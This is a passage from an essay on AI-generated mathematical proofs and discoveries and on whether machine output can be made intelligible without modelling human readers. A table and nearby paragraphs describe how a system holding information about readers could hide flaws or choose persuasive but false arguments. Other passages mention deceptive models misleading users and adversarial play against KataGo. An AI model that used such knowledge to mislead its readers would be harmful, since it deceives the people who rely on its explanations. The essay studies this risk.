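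Zador, who is not a mathematician, warns that the whole analysis was automatic. The program sorted steps by the file they were in, and did so more crudely for Fermat and Navier–Stokes than for the rest. A proof with so much redundant code might also use fields it doesn't need, so it would be worth redrawing the map for the 76,000-line version. Still, the result fits what the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told *Quanta*. In Torres's summary, he said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Few people know all of that well, and Alpöge himself admits he has little mastery of some of it.

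Zador adds that finding the proof does not seem, so far, to have required a new kind of mathematics. Understanding it might require one. Alpöge believes that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis should be simple, and that the present one is complicated because mathematicians still lack the right definition of a certain object. If he is right, understanding the proof will take more than shortening and translating what Claude wrote.

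### Are these proofs?

Many mathematicians were unhappy with the results of that autumn, and 25 Fields medallists had objected publicly in September to the way AI companies were pursuing famous problems. Two philosophers, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, go further. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue roughly as follows:

1. A proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem that does not depend on anybody's word. In principle, a reader can go through it alone.
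2. It can do this only if people can grasp its ideas and share them with one another.
3. Proofs like Alpöge's offer people no such ideas, and no insight into why the theorem holds.
4. They are therefore not proofs in the sense that mathematics needs.

The first premise describes something valuable, but it does not exclude the Riemann proof. Nobody has to trust Alpöge or Claude, because dozens of people have run the check themselves and anyone with a large enough computer can do the same. The proof therefore also differs from the "Simon says" of Tymoczko's Martians, who could not repeat Simon's work. De Toffoli and Duede might answer that running a program is not going through a proof. But they admit that in practice mathematicians trust one another about work outside their own fields, and that the independence they have in mind exists only in principle. People can also read the Lean proof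 in principle, though at ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, the original would take 16 years and the compact version 26 days.

Such a reader could confirm every step and still miss the point, so the argument depends on insight. This makes being a proof a matter of degree, since some proofs give much less insight than others. It also makes it depend on the date. Alpöge's files would not have been a proof in November 2026 but might become one in a few years, once somebody has explained them, without any change to the files. That is odd if "proof" describes the files, but natural if it describes what a community has achieved with them. De Toffoli and Duede are more persuasive on the second reading.

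The strongest reply is that the theorem is established whether or not the 17 million lines of Lean count as a proof. A philosopher who says they don't still has no reason to doubt that Robin's inequality holds for every number above 5,040. De Toffoli and Duede themselves report the standard view that informal proofs can establish their conclusions because people could, in principle, turn them into formal ones. On that view, the Riemann proof needs no such conversion because it is already formal.

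A proof that is readable but incorrect is worth much less. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean, found 293 statements false as printed, and showed that the argument depends on a step equivalent to the hypothesis. People could read the draft and discuss its ideas, but it did not prove the hypothesis.

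Brian Conrad of Stanford told the *New York Times* that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) replies that this objection belongs to a time when a proof could not exist unless its author understood it, and asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof away. Persiflage compares Alpöge to someone who took a book containing a proof off a library shelf, so that now everyone can try to read it, but concedes in a footnote that the comparison leaves out Alpöge's own part in the work.

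A commenter on the blog objected to Conrad that nobody understands the whole classification of finite simple groups either, whose proof fills thousands of pages by many authors. The comparison is only partly apt, because people wrote every part of that proof, and different people understood different parts. The Riemann proof probably contained long stretches that no one had ever followed when the kernels accepted it.

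The definition of "proof" mostly affects credit and reward. If a proof must include insight, the person who eventually explains the Riemann hypothesis will have proved it, and Alpöge and Claude will have done something else. Otherwise, explaining the theorem is a separate achievement, and mathematicians may have to find a separate way to reward it. The Clay Institute's rules for its million-dollar prize, according to 自由時報, require a solution to have been in a qualifying publication for at least two years and to have won general recognition among mathematicians, so the prize can be awarded at the end of 2028 at the earliest.

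## Moves, algorithms and designs found by machines

In 2023, Google DeepMind's AlphaDev system found a shorter program for sorting three numbers. The existing program had a step that computed the smallest of three values, A, B and C. An earlier step had already ensured that B ≤ C, so the program only needed to compare A and B. Ignoring C saved one of the program's 18 instructions. Although it is easy to see why this change works, nobody can say why AlphaDev's neural network, which had learned to write programs by trial and error, tried it.

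The solver that settled the Pythagorean triples problem is the opposite case. People wrote its search rules and can trace every step it took, but they do not know why the numbers up to 7,825 cannot be divided into two sets that each contain no Pythagorean triple. People can therefore know how a machine found something without knowing why it works, or the reverse.

AlphaDev's program for sorting three inputs is easy to check completely, because sorting depends only on the order of the inputs, and three inputs can come in only 13 orders, counting ties. The check confirms that the program sorts correctly, but not that it is the best possible. Later in 2023, Cassio Neri published an even shorter and faster version.

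### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. On move 37 of the second game, it played a move that professionals would hardly have considered, and some commentators thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo, which had first been trained on human games, estimated the probability of a person choosing the move at about 1 in 10,000. The only available check on the move was that AlphaGo went on to win the game.

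A win is much weaker evidence that a move is good than a certificate is. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The first player can force a win by taking one counter, which leaves 20. Whenever the opponent then takes k counters, the first player takes 4 − k, which leaves 16, then 12, and so on down to zero. This rule is a certificate because it answers every possible reply. A player who starts by taking two counters may also win, but only if the opponent makes a mistake.

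No such rule exists for move 37. Without one, proving that the move wins would mean answering every reply, then every reply to the answer, until the end of the game. With ten replies at each of fifty turns, that makes 10^50 lines of play. (For chess positions with at most seven pieces, computers have done this work and stored the results in tables.)

One win is also weak evidence that a particular move was good. Suppose a good move in that position would win 60% of games between these players and an ordinary one 50%, and that the move was equally likely beforehand to be good or ordinary. The win then raises the probability that the move was good from 50% to only about 55%.

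Many wins are better evidence, but they don't cover every situation either. KataGo, a freely available program, plays Go far better than any person. In 2022, researchers trained another program that did not play Go well but beat KataGo in more than 97% of games by steering them into a rare type of position that KataGo evaluated incorrectly.

### What Go players learned

If people can learn from unexplained moves, professional play should have improved after AlphaGo. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each position, the Go program KataGo chose its best move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the human one. The human move's quality score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If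 KataGo's move would win 55% of the time and the player's 52%, the player's move scores 97.

Go players' scores changed little for 66 years, then rose clearly from 2016 and 2017 onwards. Players also left familiar sequences earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, a move that created a sequence not found in earlier records scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. After AlphaGo, the gap was about 0.09 points, even though the other moves had improved by 0.60.

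Players might simply have memorized what the programs did. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The rest still improved.
- They looked at moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence with no precedent, so players can hardly have memorized the right answers. These moves improved too.
- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, and found the same improvement.
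- They added 600,000 computer moves to the records from before AlphaGo, so that copies of those moves would no longer count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

Memorization therefore cannot be the whole explanation. But the study doesn't isolate the effect of seeing moves without explanations, because strong programs became available in 2017 and players could use them to enter any position, try a different move and see what the program did next. The study also uses KataGo to measure quality, so the scores may share its blind spots.

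KataGo learned by playing against itself and has no information about how people think or learn, so in this respect it is close to a restricted AI. If professionals improved by studying with programs like it, then people can sometimes learn a lot from a machine that has no model of humans, provided they can question it freely and work out the reasons themselves. Avigad treats understanding as a set of abilities, and by that standard better play in unfamiliar positions counts as understanding, even if the players cannot put it into words. Experiments that teach chess concepts to grandmasters test this more directly.

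### Multiplying matrices

Matrices are rectangular tables of numbers. Suppose one matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d), and another has rows (e, f) and (g, h). Their product has rows (ae + bg, af + bh) and (ce + dg, cf + dh), which takes eight multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

m₁ = (a + d)(e + h)

m₂ = (c + d)e

m₃ = a(f − h)

m₄ = d(g − e)

m₅ = (a + b)h

m₆ = (c − a)(e + f)

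m₇ = (b − d)(g + h)

The rows of the product are then (m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇, m₃ + m₅) and (m₂ + m₄, m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆).

The top right entry is easy to check, since m₃ + m₅ = af − ah + ah + bh = af + bh. To check the whole answer, a checker goes through all 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations of an entry from the first matrix, an entry from the second and an entry of the answer. For each combination, the product of the first two entries must appear in that entry of the answer exactly once or not at all. For example, ah should not appear in the top left entry, and it doesn't, because adding m₁ introduces it and subtracting m₅ cancels it.

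Saving one multiplication matters because the letters can stand for whole blocks of a larger matrix. Each doubling in size then requires seven times as many multiplications instead of eight. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, the number of multiplications falls from about 1.07 billion to 282 million.

Checking the 64 conditions confirms that the method works but does not show why seven multiplications are enough. Strassen's formulas seemed arbitrary until Joshua Grochow and Cristopher Moore derived them in 2017 from a symmetrical arrangement of vectors. Their derivation extends to larger matrices but does not give the best methods for them.

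DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) treated the search for matrix multiplication methods as a game. The board is a table of the required products, each move subtracts what one multiplication contributes, and the player tries to reduce every entry to zero in as few moves as possible. For 4 × 4 matrices, using Strassen's method twice takes 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor found a method with 47, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0.

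AlphaEvolve (2025), also from DeepMind, has language models write and revise programs, and keeps those that score well on an automatic test. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve matched the best known method of matrix multiplication for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and improved on it for 14. One of its methods multiplies 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. A computer can quickly check the 4,096 conditions that such a method must satisfy.

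People could adapt some of these methods without knowing why they exist. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removes the complex numbers from the 4 × 4 case. It also adapts AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying a 3 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 7 matrix with 63 multiplications, by multiplying some rows and columns by i, the square root of −1. Undoing this at the end gives a valid method again, and the right choice of rows and columns leaves only ordinary fractions. This technique comes from the general theory of matrices and doesn't depend on knowing why 63 multiplications are enough.

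These methods can be checked completely because each is for one size. AlphaEvolve can also look for constructions that work for every whole number n, and then a test covers only some cases. In one experiment in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the researchers asked for a construction for all n but scored it only on perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found the best answer for every perfect square. Sometimes it wrote a program that produced the right construction directly, and sometimes it came across a program that worked without identifying the principle behind it. One program of the second kind was optimal for only some of the numbers that aren't perfect squares. Someone who knew why the construction worked on squares could have predicted where it would fail.

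### Current records

For 3 × 3 matrices, the record of 23 multiplications dates from 1976. Proving that 22 are too few means ruling out every possible method that uses 22. Rousseau (2026), in *Lower Bound of 22 for 3x3 Matrix Multiplication over the Integers*, showed that 21 are too few. Later the same month, *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) proved that 23 are needed in arithmetic modulo 2. Methods with whole-number coefficients therefore need 23 as well, because replacing each coefficient by its remainder on division by 2 would turn any such method with 22 multiplications into one that works modulo 2. A method that uses halves could still need fewer than 23.

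The number of additions needed to multiply two 3×3 matrices with 23 multiplications fell from 60 in August 2025 to 51 in September 2026. *51 Additions per Recursive Step for Rank-23 3×3 Matrix Multiplication* (2026) gives a machine-checked method that uses 51.

The number of operations needed to multiply very large matrices depends mainly on the exponent ω, the smallest number such that multiplying n × n matrices takes roughly n^ω operations. Elementary bounds put ω between 2 and 3 (*Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, 2026), and Strassen's method shows that it is at most log₂ 7, or about 2.81. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues lowered the best upper bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177 in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (August 2026). They relied on an earlier theorem, by which any set of numbers that meets certain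 conditions gives a bound on ω. The team used an optimization program that AlphaEvolve had improved to adjust about 7 million numbers to make the bound as low as possible, and then certified the result rigorously. People understand why such a set of numbers proves a bound, but they could learn hardly anything from reading the numbers.

The record lasted two months. On October 6, OpenAI proved that ω is at most 9/4, and on November 24 it proved that ω is exactly 9/4. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) was more surprised by the proof that ω is greater than 2 than by the value itself, because he had not expected proving that bound to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. The proof takes 111 pages, and OpenAI released a machine-checked version of part of it (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*).

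### An algorithm that people rewrote

Suppose several towns need a cable network, and each possible link between two towns has a price. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects them all. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, November 2026) gives a method for finding one in linear time, meaning that the running time is at most a fixed multiple of the number of links. Computer scientists had known a linear-time method since 1995, but it relied on random choices. The best earlier method without them took slightly longer than linear time.

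A program can check in linear time whether a given tree is the cheapest, by confirming that no unused link costs less than any link on the tree's path between the same two towns. But the new result, that the algorithm finds the cheapest tree for every network and always in linear time, requires a proof.

The authors wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that they then verified the argument, simplified it and clarified it. Nobody knows how the model came up with the ideas, but people can explain how the algorithm works.

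It relies on a simple rule. If the link from A to B costs 1, the link from B to C costs 2 and the link from A to C costs 3, the last is unnecessary, because the other two already connect A and C and each costs less. The difficulty is to find enough cheap detours quickly. Bosagh Zadeh (2026), in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree*, describes the main technique, called Find and Project, which he adapted for his own algorithm:

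1. Each town lists its cheapest links to a limited number of neighbours.
2. The algorithm picks a small set of towns, called portals, so that every full list includes at least one portal.
3. It replaces a link between two towns by a link between their portals. This gives a much smaller network, which it treats in the same way.
4. If it finds a cheap detour in the small network, it can translate the detour back to the original one, as long as the links from the two towns to their portals are also cheap enough.

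Others built on the algorithm within days. By November 27, Eriksson had shown that 944m price comparisons are enough, and Bosagh Zadeh reduced this to less than 5.824m. He also proved that some networks require more than 1.641m. Bosagh Zadeh developed his arguments with the help of ChatGPT and Codex, so this, like Axiom's extension of the Riemann proof, is weaker evidence of human understanding than it might seem.

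People don't always fully understand their own inventions either, as an older algorithm for the same problem shows. According to lecture notes from the University of Illinois, Pettie and Ramachandran proved in 2002 that their algorithm was the fastest possible, up to a constant factor, without knowing how fast that was. Since a linear-time algorithm exists, theirs must also run in linear time.

### Circuits, chips and detectors

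People rely on tests and simulations to check physical devices. In 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used artificial evolution to design a circuit that distinguished a tone of 1 kilohertz from one of 10 kilohertz. He started with random settings for a reprogrammable chip, tested each on the chip itself, kept the best and varied them over thousands of generations. Although every step of the search could be inspected, the resulting circuit was very hard to understand. It had no clock to keep time, and it worked less well when Thompson disabled certain cells that had no wired connection to the output.

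The circuit worked less well on a different part of the same chip and outside the temperatures at which it had evolved, so it apparently relied on physical peculiarities of the chip. Because nobody knew why it worked, nobody could tell in advance which test conditions mattered. Thompson and Paul Layzell later explained part of the mechanism.

In 2024, Kaushik Sengupta of Princeton and his colleagues published a method for designing radio chips. A program divides a small area into squares that are either metal or empty. A neural network predicts how each pattern will affect radio waves, and a search algorithm looks for patterns with the desired behaviour. Even a grid of 16 by 16 squares allows about 10^77 patterns. The resulting shapes look almost random, and Sengupta says people cannot really understand them.

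The team could check a finished design without trusting the neural network, by simulating it with the standard equations of electromagnetism and then building the chip and measuring it. In principle, these equations explain how every pattern behaves, but they do not give a short account of what each part is for, which an engineer would need to modify the design by hand.

Mario Krenn and his colleagues used automated search to design detectors for gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space caused by events such as black hole collisions. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023) presents more than 50 designs that outperform planned detectors in simulations. Some looked strange at first. One sent light around an extra three-kilometre ring before measuring it. It took the researchers months to work out that the ring reduced quantum noise, by a principle physicists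 had described decades earlier.

The researchers could therefore explain at least some of the designs, but nobody has built one of these detectors. A simulation leaves out some features of the real world, so a search through huge numbers of designs may find one that performs better in the simulation than it would if built.

### When an opaque discovery does no harm

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), the philosopher Eamon Duede argues that scientists can often use a neural network safely without understanding how it works. The argument relies on an old distinction between how people arrive at an idea and their reasons for accepting it. A network's output may only suggest where to look. If scientists then justify their conclusion without relying on the network, it doesn't matter that nobody understands how the network produced its output.

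Mathematicians suspected that a knot's signature, a number that comes from algebra, was related to the knot's geometry. They trained a neural network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Three of the measurements mattered most to the predictions. The mathematicians used them to define a new quantity, the slope, and guessed how it was related to the signature. They found counterexamples to their first guess, corrected it and proved the new version without using the network.

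Duede's second example is predicting where aftershocks will follow an earthquake. A network scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, while the existing theory scored 0.583. Researchers then found that three known measures of stress accounted for nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. In 2019, Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched the network's score with a formula that had only two adjustable numbers. This suggests that people who accept an opaque model may overlook a much simpler one, though it doesn't refute Duede's argument.

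The argument clearly holds for AlphaDev's program, the matrix methods and the spanning-tree algorithm, because people can confirm each result without knowing where it came from. It holds for the measured performance of the radio chips, and less firmly for the gravitational-wave detectors, which have passed tests only in simulation. It didn't hold for move 37 in 2016, when the main reason to think the move was good was that AlphaGo had chosen it and won. It doesn't fully cover the study of Go players, because Shin and colleagues used KataGo's estimates to measure quality. Duede himself says opacity remains a problem when scientists treat a network's output as a finding, and gives protein structure prediction as an example.

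Even where Duede's argument holds, it removes only the worry about how a machine found its result. In both of his examples, people ended up with something they could explain, either a theorem with an ordinary proof or a few physical quantities. The method for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications is just as well justified, but its justification is a list of 4,096 conditions that all happen to hold. Duede's later objection to the Riemann proof, made with De Toffoli, is about results that are justified but not understood, so it is compatible with his defence of opaque discovery.

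## Whether intelligibility can be defined without reference to human minds

AlphaDev had no information about the people who would read its sorting program, yet they can easily see why the missing instruction was unnecessary. A restricted AI can therefore produce something readable by luck. Getting readable answers from it reliably is harder, and the argument that this would take a human model rests on three claims:

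1. An output is readable only relative to some reader.
2. A system that aims at readable output needs information about that reader.
3. Any such information is a human model of the dangerous kind.

If all three claims hold, nobody can build a restricted AI that reliably explains its results. Computer scientists have studied a simpler version of the problem, which helps to test the claims. In *teaching theory*, a teacher who knows a rule picks examples of it for a learner, and researchers ask how many examples the learner needs.

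### Teaching a rule with examples

Suppose a rule labels each whole number from 1 to n "yes" if it is at or above some threshold and "no" if it is below. The learner knows the rule has this form but doesn't know the threshold, which could be anything from 1 (every number is a yes) to n + 1 (every number is a no).

*The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) works through the case where n is 10 and the threshold is 9. The teacher shows that 8 is a no, which rules out every threshold up to 8, and that 9 is a yes, which rules out 10 and 11. Any *consistent* learner, meaning one whose guess always fits the examples so far, must then guess 9.

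Thresholds at the two ends need only one example. Showing that 10 is a no, for instance, leaves only 11. In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns define the *teaching dimension* of a class of rules as the smallest number of examples a teacher needs to be able to single out any rule in it. For thresholds it is 2, however large n is.

A good teacher saves the learner a lot of work. Zhu (2012), in *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners*, compares teaching a threshold with two well-chosen examples to learning it without a teacher. If the numbers go up to a million, a learner who chooses which numbers to ask about needs about 20 questions, because each answer can halve the possible thresholds. A learner who sees a thousand random examples will typically still be unsure about a stretch of about 2,000 numbers.

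The two examples work for every consistent learner who already knows that the rule is a threshold. A learner who thought that any pattern of yes and no was possible would have 1,024 candidates for the numbers 1 to 10 instead of 11, and the teacher would have to go through all ten numbers. The teaching dimension therefore depends on a fact about the learner, namely which alternatives the learner considers possible.

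A teacher who also knows how the learner guesses can use fewer examples. Suppose the learner always picks the largest threshold that fits. Showing that 9 is a yes leaves the thresholds 1 to 9, and the learner picks 9, so one example is enough. A learner who always picks the smallest threshold that fits would pick 1 from the same example, and needs to see that 8 is a no instead. Liu and Zhu therefore write the teaching dimension as a function of both the rule and the learner.

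Knowing the learner saves only one example here, but in other cases it can save infinitely many. In *Preference-based Teaching*, Gao, Ries and colleagues (2017) consider rules under which every real number from 0 up to and including some limit is a yes. Suppose the limit is 0.3. However close the teacher's lowest "no" example is to 0.3, a limit between the two still fits, so no finite list of examples works for every consistent learner. If the teacher knows that the learner prefers the smallest limit that fits, showing that 0.3 is a yes is enough.

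Readability therefore depends on the reader, as de Regt and Dieks held for scientific theories. But a definition need not mention human minds. These definitions mention only an abstract learner, such as one that always picks the largest threshold. Somebody still has to find out whether actual people learn that way.

### The cost of not knowing the reader

A writer who lacks information about readers can sometimes compensate by saying more, as a teacher does by showing two examples instead of one. Hans Freudenthal tried this in 1960 with a message called LINCOS. Juba and Williams's *Massive Online Teaching to Bounded Learners* describes it as an attempt to teach human knowledge to any intelligent being, including aliens. The message begins with a long series of examples of basic ideas, such as equality between whole numbers, and uses those to introduce harder ones.

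An explanation written for everybody can need to be extremely long. Suppose that a prize is in one of m boxes or in none of them. To teach every consistent learner that there is no prize, the teacher has to open all m boxes, because m − 1 empty boxes are still compatible with a prize in the last one. *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (2019) gives this reason in abstract form. If the learner already knew that there was a prize, the teacher would only have to open the box containing it.

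Juba and Williams prove that the teacher has to open every box even if all the learners are very simple. In their proof, each learner starts by guessing that the prize is in one particular box, and if it sees that this box is empty, it concludes that there is no prize. A teacher who knows a learner's guess needs to open only that box, but one who teaches all the learners at once has to open every box. If each box has its own label of 20 binary digits, there are 1,048,576 boxes. They also prove that a lesson designed for one known learner can always be fairly short. If the labels have n digits and the learner has s bits of memory, the lesson's length is at most proportional to n × s, for any rule the learner can learn.

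A formal proof resembles a lesson in teaching theory that must work for all learners. It skips no steps, so anyone who can apply the rules can follow it, whatever else they know, but it may be extremely long. An explanation for a particular reader can go straight to the step that the reader doubts. The comparison is loose because a lesson in teaching theory succeeds if the learner ends up with the right rule, and someone can learn that a threshold is 9 without knowing why it is 9.

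A writer can also learn about readers by asking them. In *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017), the teacher cannot fully observe the learner's model, so it tests the learner and uses the results to choose the next examples. The learner provably learns faster this way than from passive training. In the boxes example, asking a learner which box it has in mind would replace up to a million examples. A restricted AI that worked like this would start with no information about people but collect some from every reader.

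A system doesn't need information about its readers if they can choose the examples themselves. A reader who suspects a particular box can ask to see inside it, and the system needs only information about the boxes. Go players can question KataGo in much the same way. Somebody still has to know what a reader finds unclear, but that can be the reader. Choosing examples is more work for the reader, as with the 20 questions that replace two examples, and someone who faces 17 million lines of code may not know what to ask.

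### Grades of information about readers

Even if a system needs some information about its readers, that information may not be dangerous. *Thoughts on Human Models* warns that a system with a good psychological model of people could infer what mistakes they might make, which loopholes they might overlook and how they would respond. Some kinds of information about readers would be much more useful for these inferences than others.

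| Information | Example | How a system could misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed format rule written by people | Restate the goal whenever it changes | Hardly at all |
| A limit on memory or steps | Never rely on more than seven facts at once | Put a flaw where readers lose track |
| A library of known mathematics | Readers know that the sum of two even numbers is even | Hide a flaw among steps that readers skip |
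| A prediction of what will persuade | This reader trusts arguments from symmetry | Choose whichever bad argument looks best |

A limit on memory or steps, sometimes called the human window, is roughly the same for most people and reveals little about any individual. A library records what mathematicians have proved, and only indirectly how they think. A system could compare thousands of drafts by how convincing they would look only if it could predict what will persuade people. Kumar and Garrabrant feared the kind of pressure created by such comparisons most.

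The danger also depends on how readers decide what to believe. Suppose a teacher wants to mislead a learner who always picks the smallest threshold that fits. If the teacher truthfully shows that 9 is a yes, the learner will believe that every number is. But true examples cannot mislead a learner who waits until only one threshold fits, however much the teacher knows. A proof assistant's kernel resembles this cautious learner, but it doesn't check explanations. A persuasive explanation could still give people a wrong idea of why a theorem holds or where else its method would work.

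Kumar and Garrabrant would probably resist this kind of grading. They write that modelling people should be done very well if it is a good idea, and not at all if it is a bad one. Garrabrant also argued later that a ban on modelling people was enforceable only because it was crude. An inspector who found a harmless memory limit inside a neural network would struggle to show that the network contained nothing more. One answer is to keep the information out of the network and put it in rules that people write and can read.

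### A prover with hand-written rules

*A fully automatic problem solver with human-style output* (Ganesalingam and Gowers, 2013) describes a program that relies on such rules. The program proves elementary theorems and writes the proofs in ordinary mathematical English. One theorem concerns a function f that never sends two different inputs to the same output. If f sends a member of a set A and a member of a set B to x, then f sends an element that belongs to both sets to x. The program's proof takes a y in A and a z in B with f(y) = f(z) = x. Since f sends different inputs to different outputs, y = z, so y belongs to both sets.

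Ganesalingam and Gowers gave the program a list of possible moves, which they ordered by studying how people solve such problems. At each stage the program makes the first move on the list that applies, and it never backtracks. Moves that draw conclusions from what it already has rank high on the list, and moves that replace a term by its definition rank low. A small library of known facts, such as that a < c if a < b and b ≤ c, lets it take some steps at once.

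Each type of move has a sentence template with gaps for the facts involved. A second stage removes repetition, following the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should not give more information than needed. For example, if one sentence has just established that x is in A, the next begins "Therefore, since A is open" instead of "Since A is open and x is in A".

Ganesalingam and Gowers asked an undergraduate and a doctoral student to prove five theorems that the program had also proved. They posted all 15 proofs on Gowers's blog in random order and invited readers to comment and award points for clarity and style, without mentioning a program. Nobody suspected that one was involved, but for most of the theorems readers preferred the proofs by people. In a second test, readers knew that one of the three proofs of each theorem came from a program, and voted on which one. At least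 300 people voted on each theorem. About half picked the right proof, compared with the third expected from guessing. Many had noticed that one proof in each set ended with "we are done".

The program's proofs could therefore pass as human without being especially clear, and neither test measured how well readers understood them. Readers often complained that the program explained how it had found a quantity it needed instead of just stating it. Yet Poincaré thought that most people want to know why the steps of a proof come in the order they do, so readers may give points for something other than what helps them understand.

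The program shows that not all information about readers is dangerous. Its rules contain a lot about how mathematicians think and write, but no part of the program predicts how a reader will react, so it could not use the rules to pick a persuasive bad proof.

Ganesalingam and Gowers's program also shows how little sentence templates can do by themselves. It solves only routine problems, which a good mathematician would typically solve easily and without backtracking, and existing provers could already solve them. Ganesalingam and Gowers say that the program could not write in a human style if it did not closely mirror the way mathematicians think. Templates would therefore do little for the Riemann proof, whose steps a person would not naturally take.

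A program could find a proof by a method alien to humans and then write a smooth human-style account of it. Ganesalingam and Gowers ruled this out for their own program because they wanted its sentences to report steps it had actually taken, in the order it took them. The danger is that the account may not match the proof, as happened with OpenAI's written and formal Navier–Stokes proofs.

### Models that study their users

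Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, want machines to have much more information about their readers. In *agentic interpretability*, a language model helps a person understand the model through a long conversation, while tracking what the person knows and has misunderstood. The main aim is to help people understand AI models, but they also want models to teach people things that no person yet knows.

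One thought experiment involves a model that tries hard to explain but has no information about the user. It might succeed with simple ideas, but it would depend on "luck or verbosity", and users would have to keep reminding it that they were not familiar with string theory. Teaching theory has examples of both. Showing a learner only that 9 is a yes works by luck, if the learner happens to pick the largest threshold that fits, and opening a million boxes works by verbosity. The argument shows that explaining without a model of the user is inefficient, not that it is impossible.

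In one hypothetical example, a machine chess tutor infers that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It then designs puzzles slightly beyond what the player could solve alone. This follows the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn most from tasks they can manage only with guidance. A machine with information only about chess could rank puzzles by how hard they were for it to solve, but it could not identify the ones just beyond this player's ability.

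Kim and colleagues accept that their approach relies on a cooperative model. They think methods that inspect a model's internals may be better suited to high-stakes safety work, because a deceptive model could mislead the user in conversation. They suggest that researchers could question a model while altering parts of its internals, and compare its explanations with what happens. A false story should be harder to keep up under those conditions, but they did not test this idea and leave it for future research. It would also be difficult to measure how well any such conversation works, because the user's replies are part of the method and vary from user to user.

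A system can also contain detailed information about people, with whatever risks that brings, and still produce a proof they cannot read, as the Riemann proof shows. The model behind that proof must have contained far more information about mathematicians than Ganesalingam and Gowers's templates did. But Alpöge had not aimed at readability, so the case does not refute the claim that aiming at it requires information about readers.

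### New words for machine concepts

People could expand what readers can understand instead of fitting explanations to them. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) start from the premise that machines form concepts that people lack, and argue that people should learn new words for them. A useful new word is general enough to apply in many situations but specific enough to be informative. Mathematicians often introduce such words. For example, the word "norm" helps to explain Diophantus's identity about sums of two squares, and Alpöge suspects that the Riemann proof is complicated because a definition is missing.

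One objection is that existing words are enough, because a sufficiently long description can express any concept. Hewitt and colleagues concede that this may be possible, but point out that people cannot easily reuse a long description or combine it with other ideas. Someone without the word "house" could describe one each time, but would find it hard to build "houseboat" or "courthouse" from that description. Another objection is that the concepts of machines and people will converge as models improve. Hewitt and colleagues expect them to diverge once machines can do things that people cannot.

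Their own experiment tests a much simpler idea. They added new words to a language model's vocabulary without changing the rest of the model, and trained one of these words to control the length of the model's answers. This mostly teaches the model a human concept, although they also trained a word for the model's own concept of a good answer.

Chess provides better evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts. Hewitt and colleagues recount how researchers extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that had learned chess by playing against itself, and taught them to four grandmasters, each of whom had won a world championship title. AlphaZero had no model of the grandmasters, so a restricted AI might supply ideas in the same way if people extracted and taught them. However, the study had only four pupils, and the researchers had looked for concepts that seemed teachable.

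The researchers also chose champions because AlphaZero's ideas were more likely to be within a champion's reach. Hewitt and colleagues also take from Vygotsky the condition that a new word helps only if the concept lies just beyond what the learner already understands. Someone therefore had to know roughly what the players could do. In this experiment it was the researchers, who used that knowledge to choose both the players and the lessons.

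## Training machines to be readable, with human and machine readers

Ganesalingam and Gowers made their program readable by writing its rules themselves. Developers of current AI systems would more likely use *reinforcement learning*, in which a system produces outputs, receives a score for each and gradually produces more of the kind that scores well. People can read and score the outputs, but they are slow and expensive, so researchers have also used weaker machines.

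### Training on human approval

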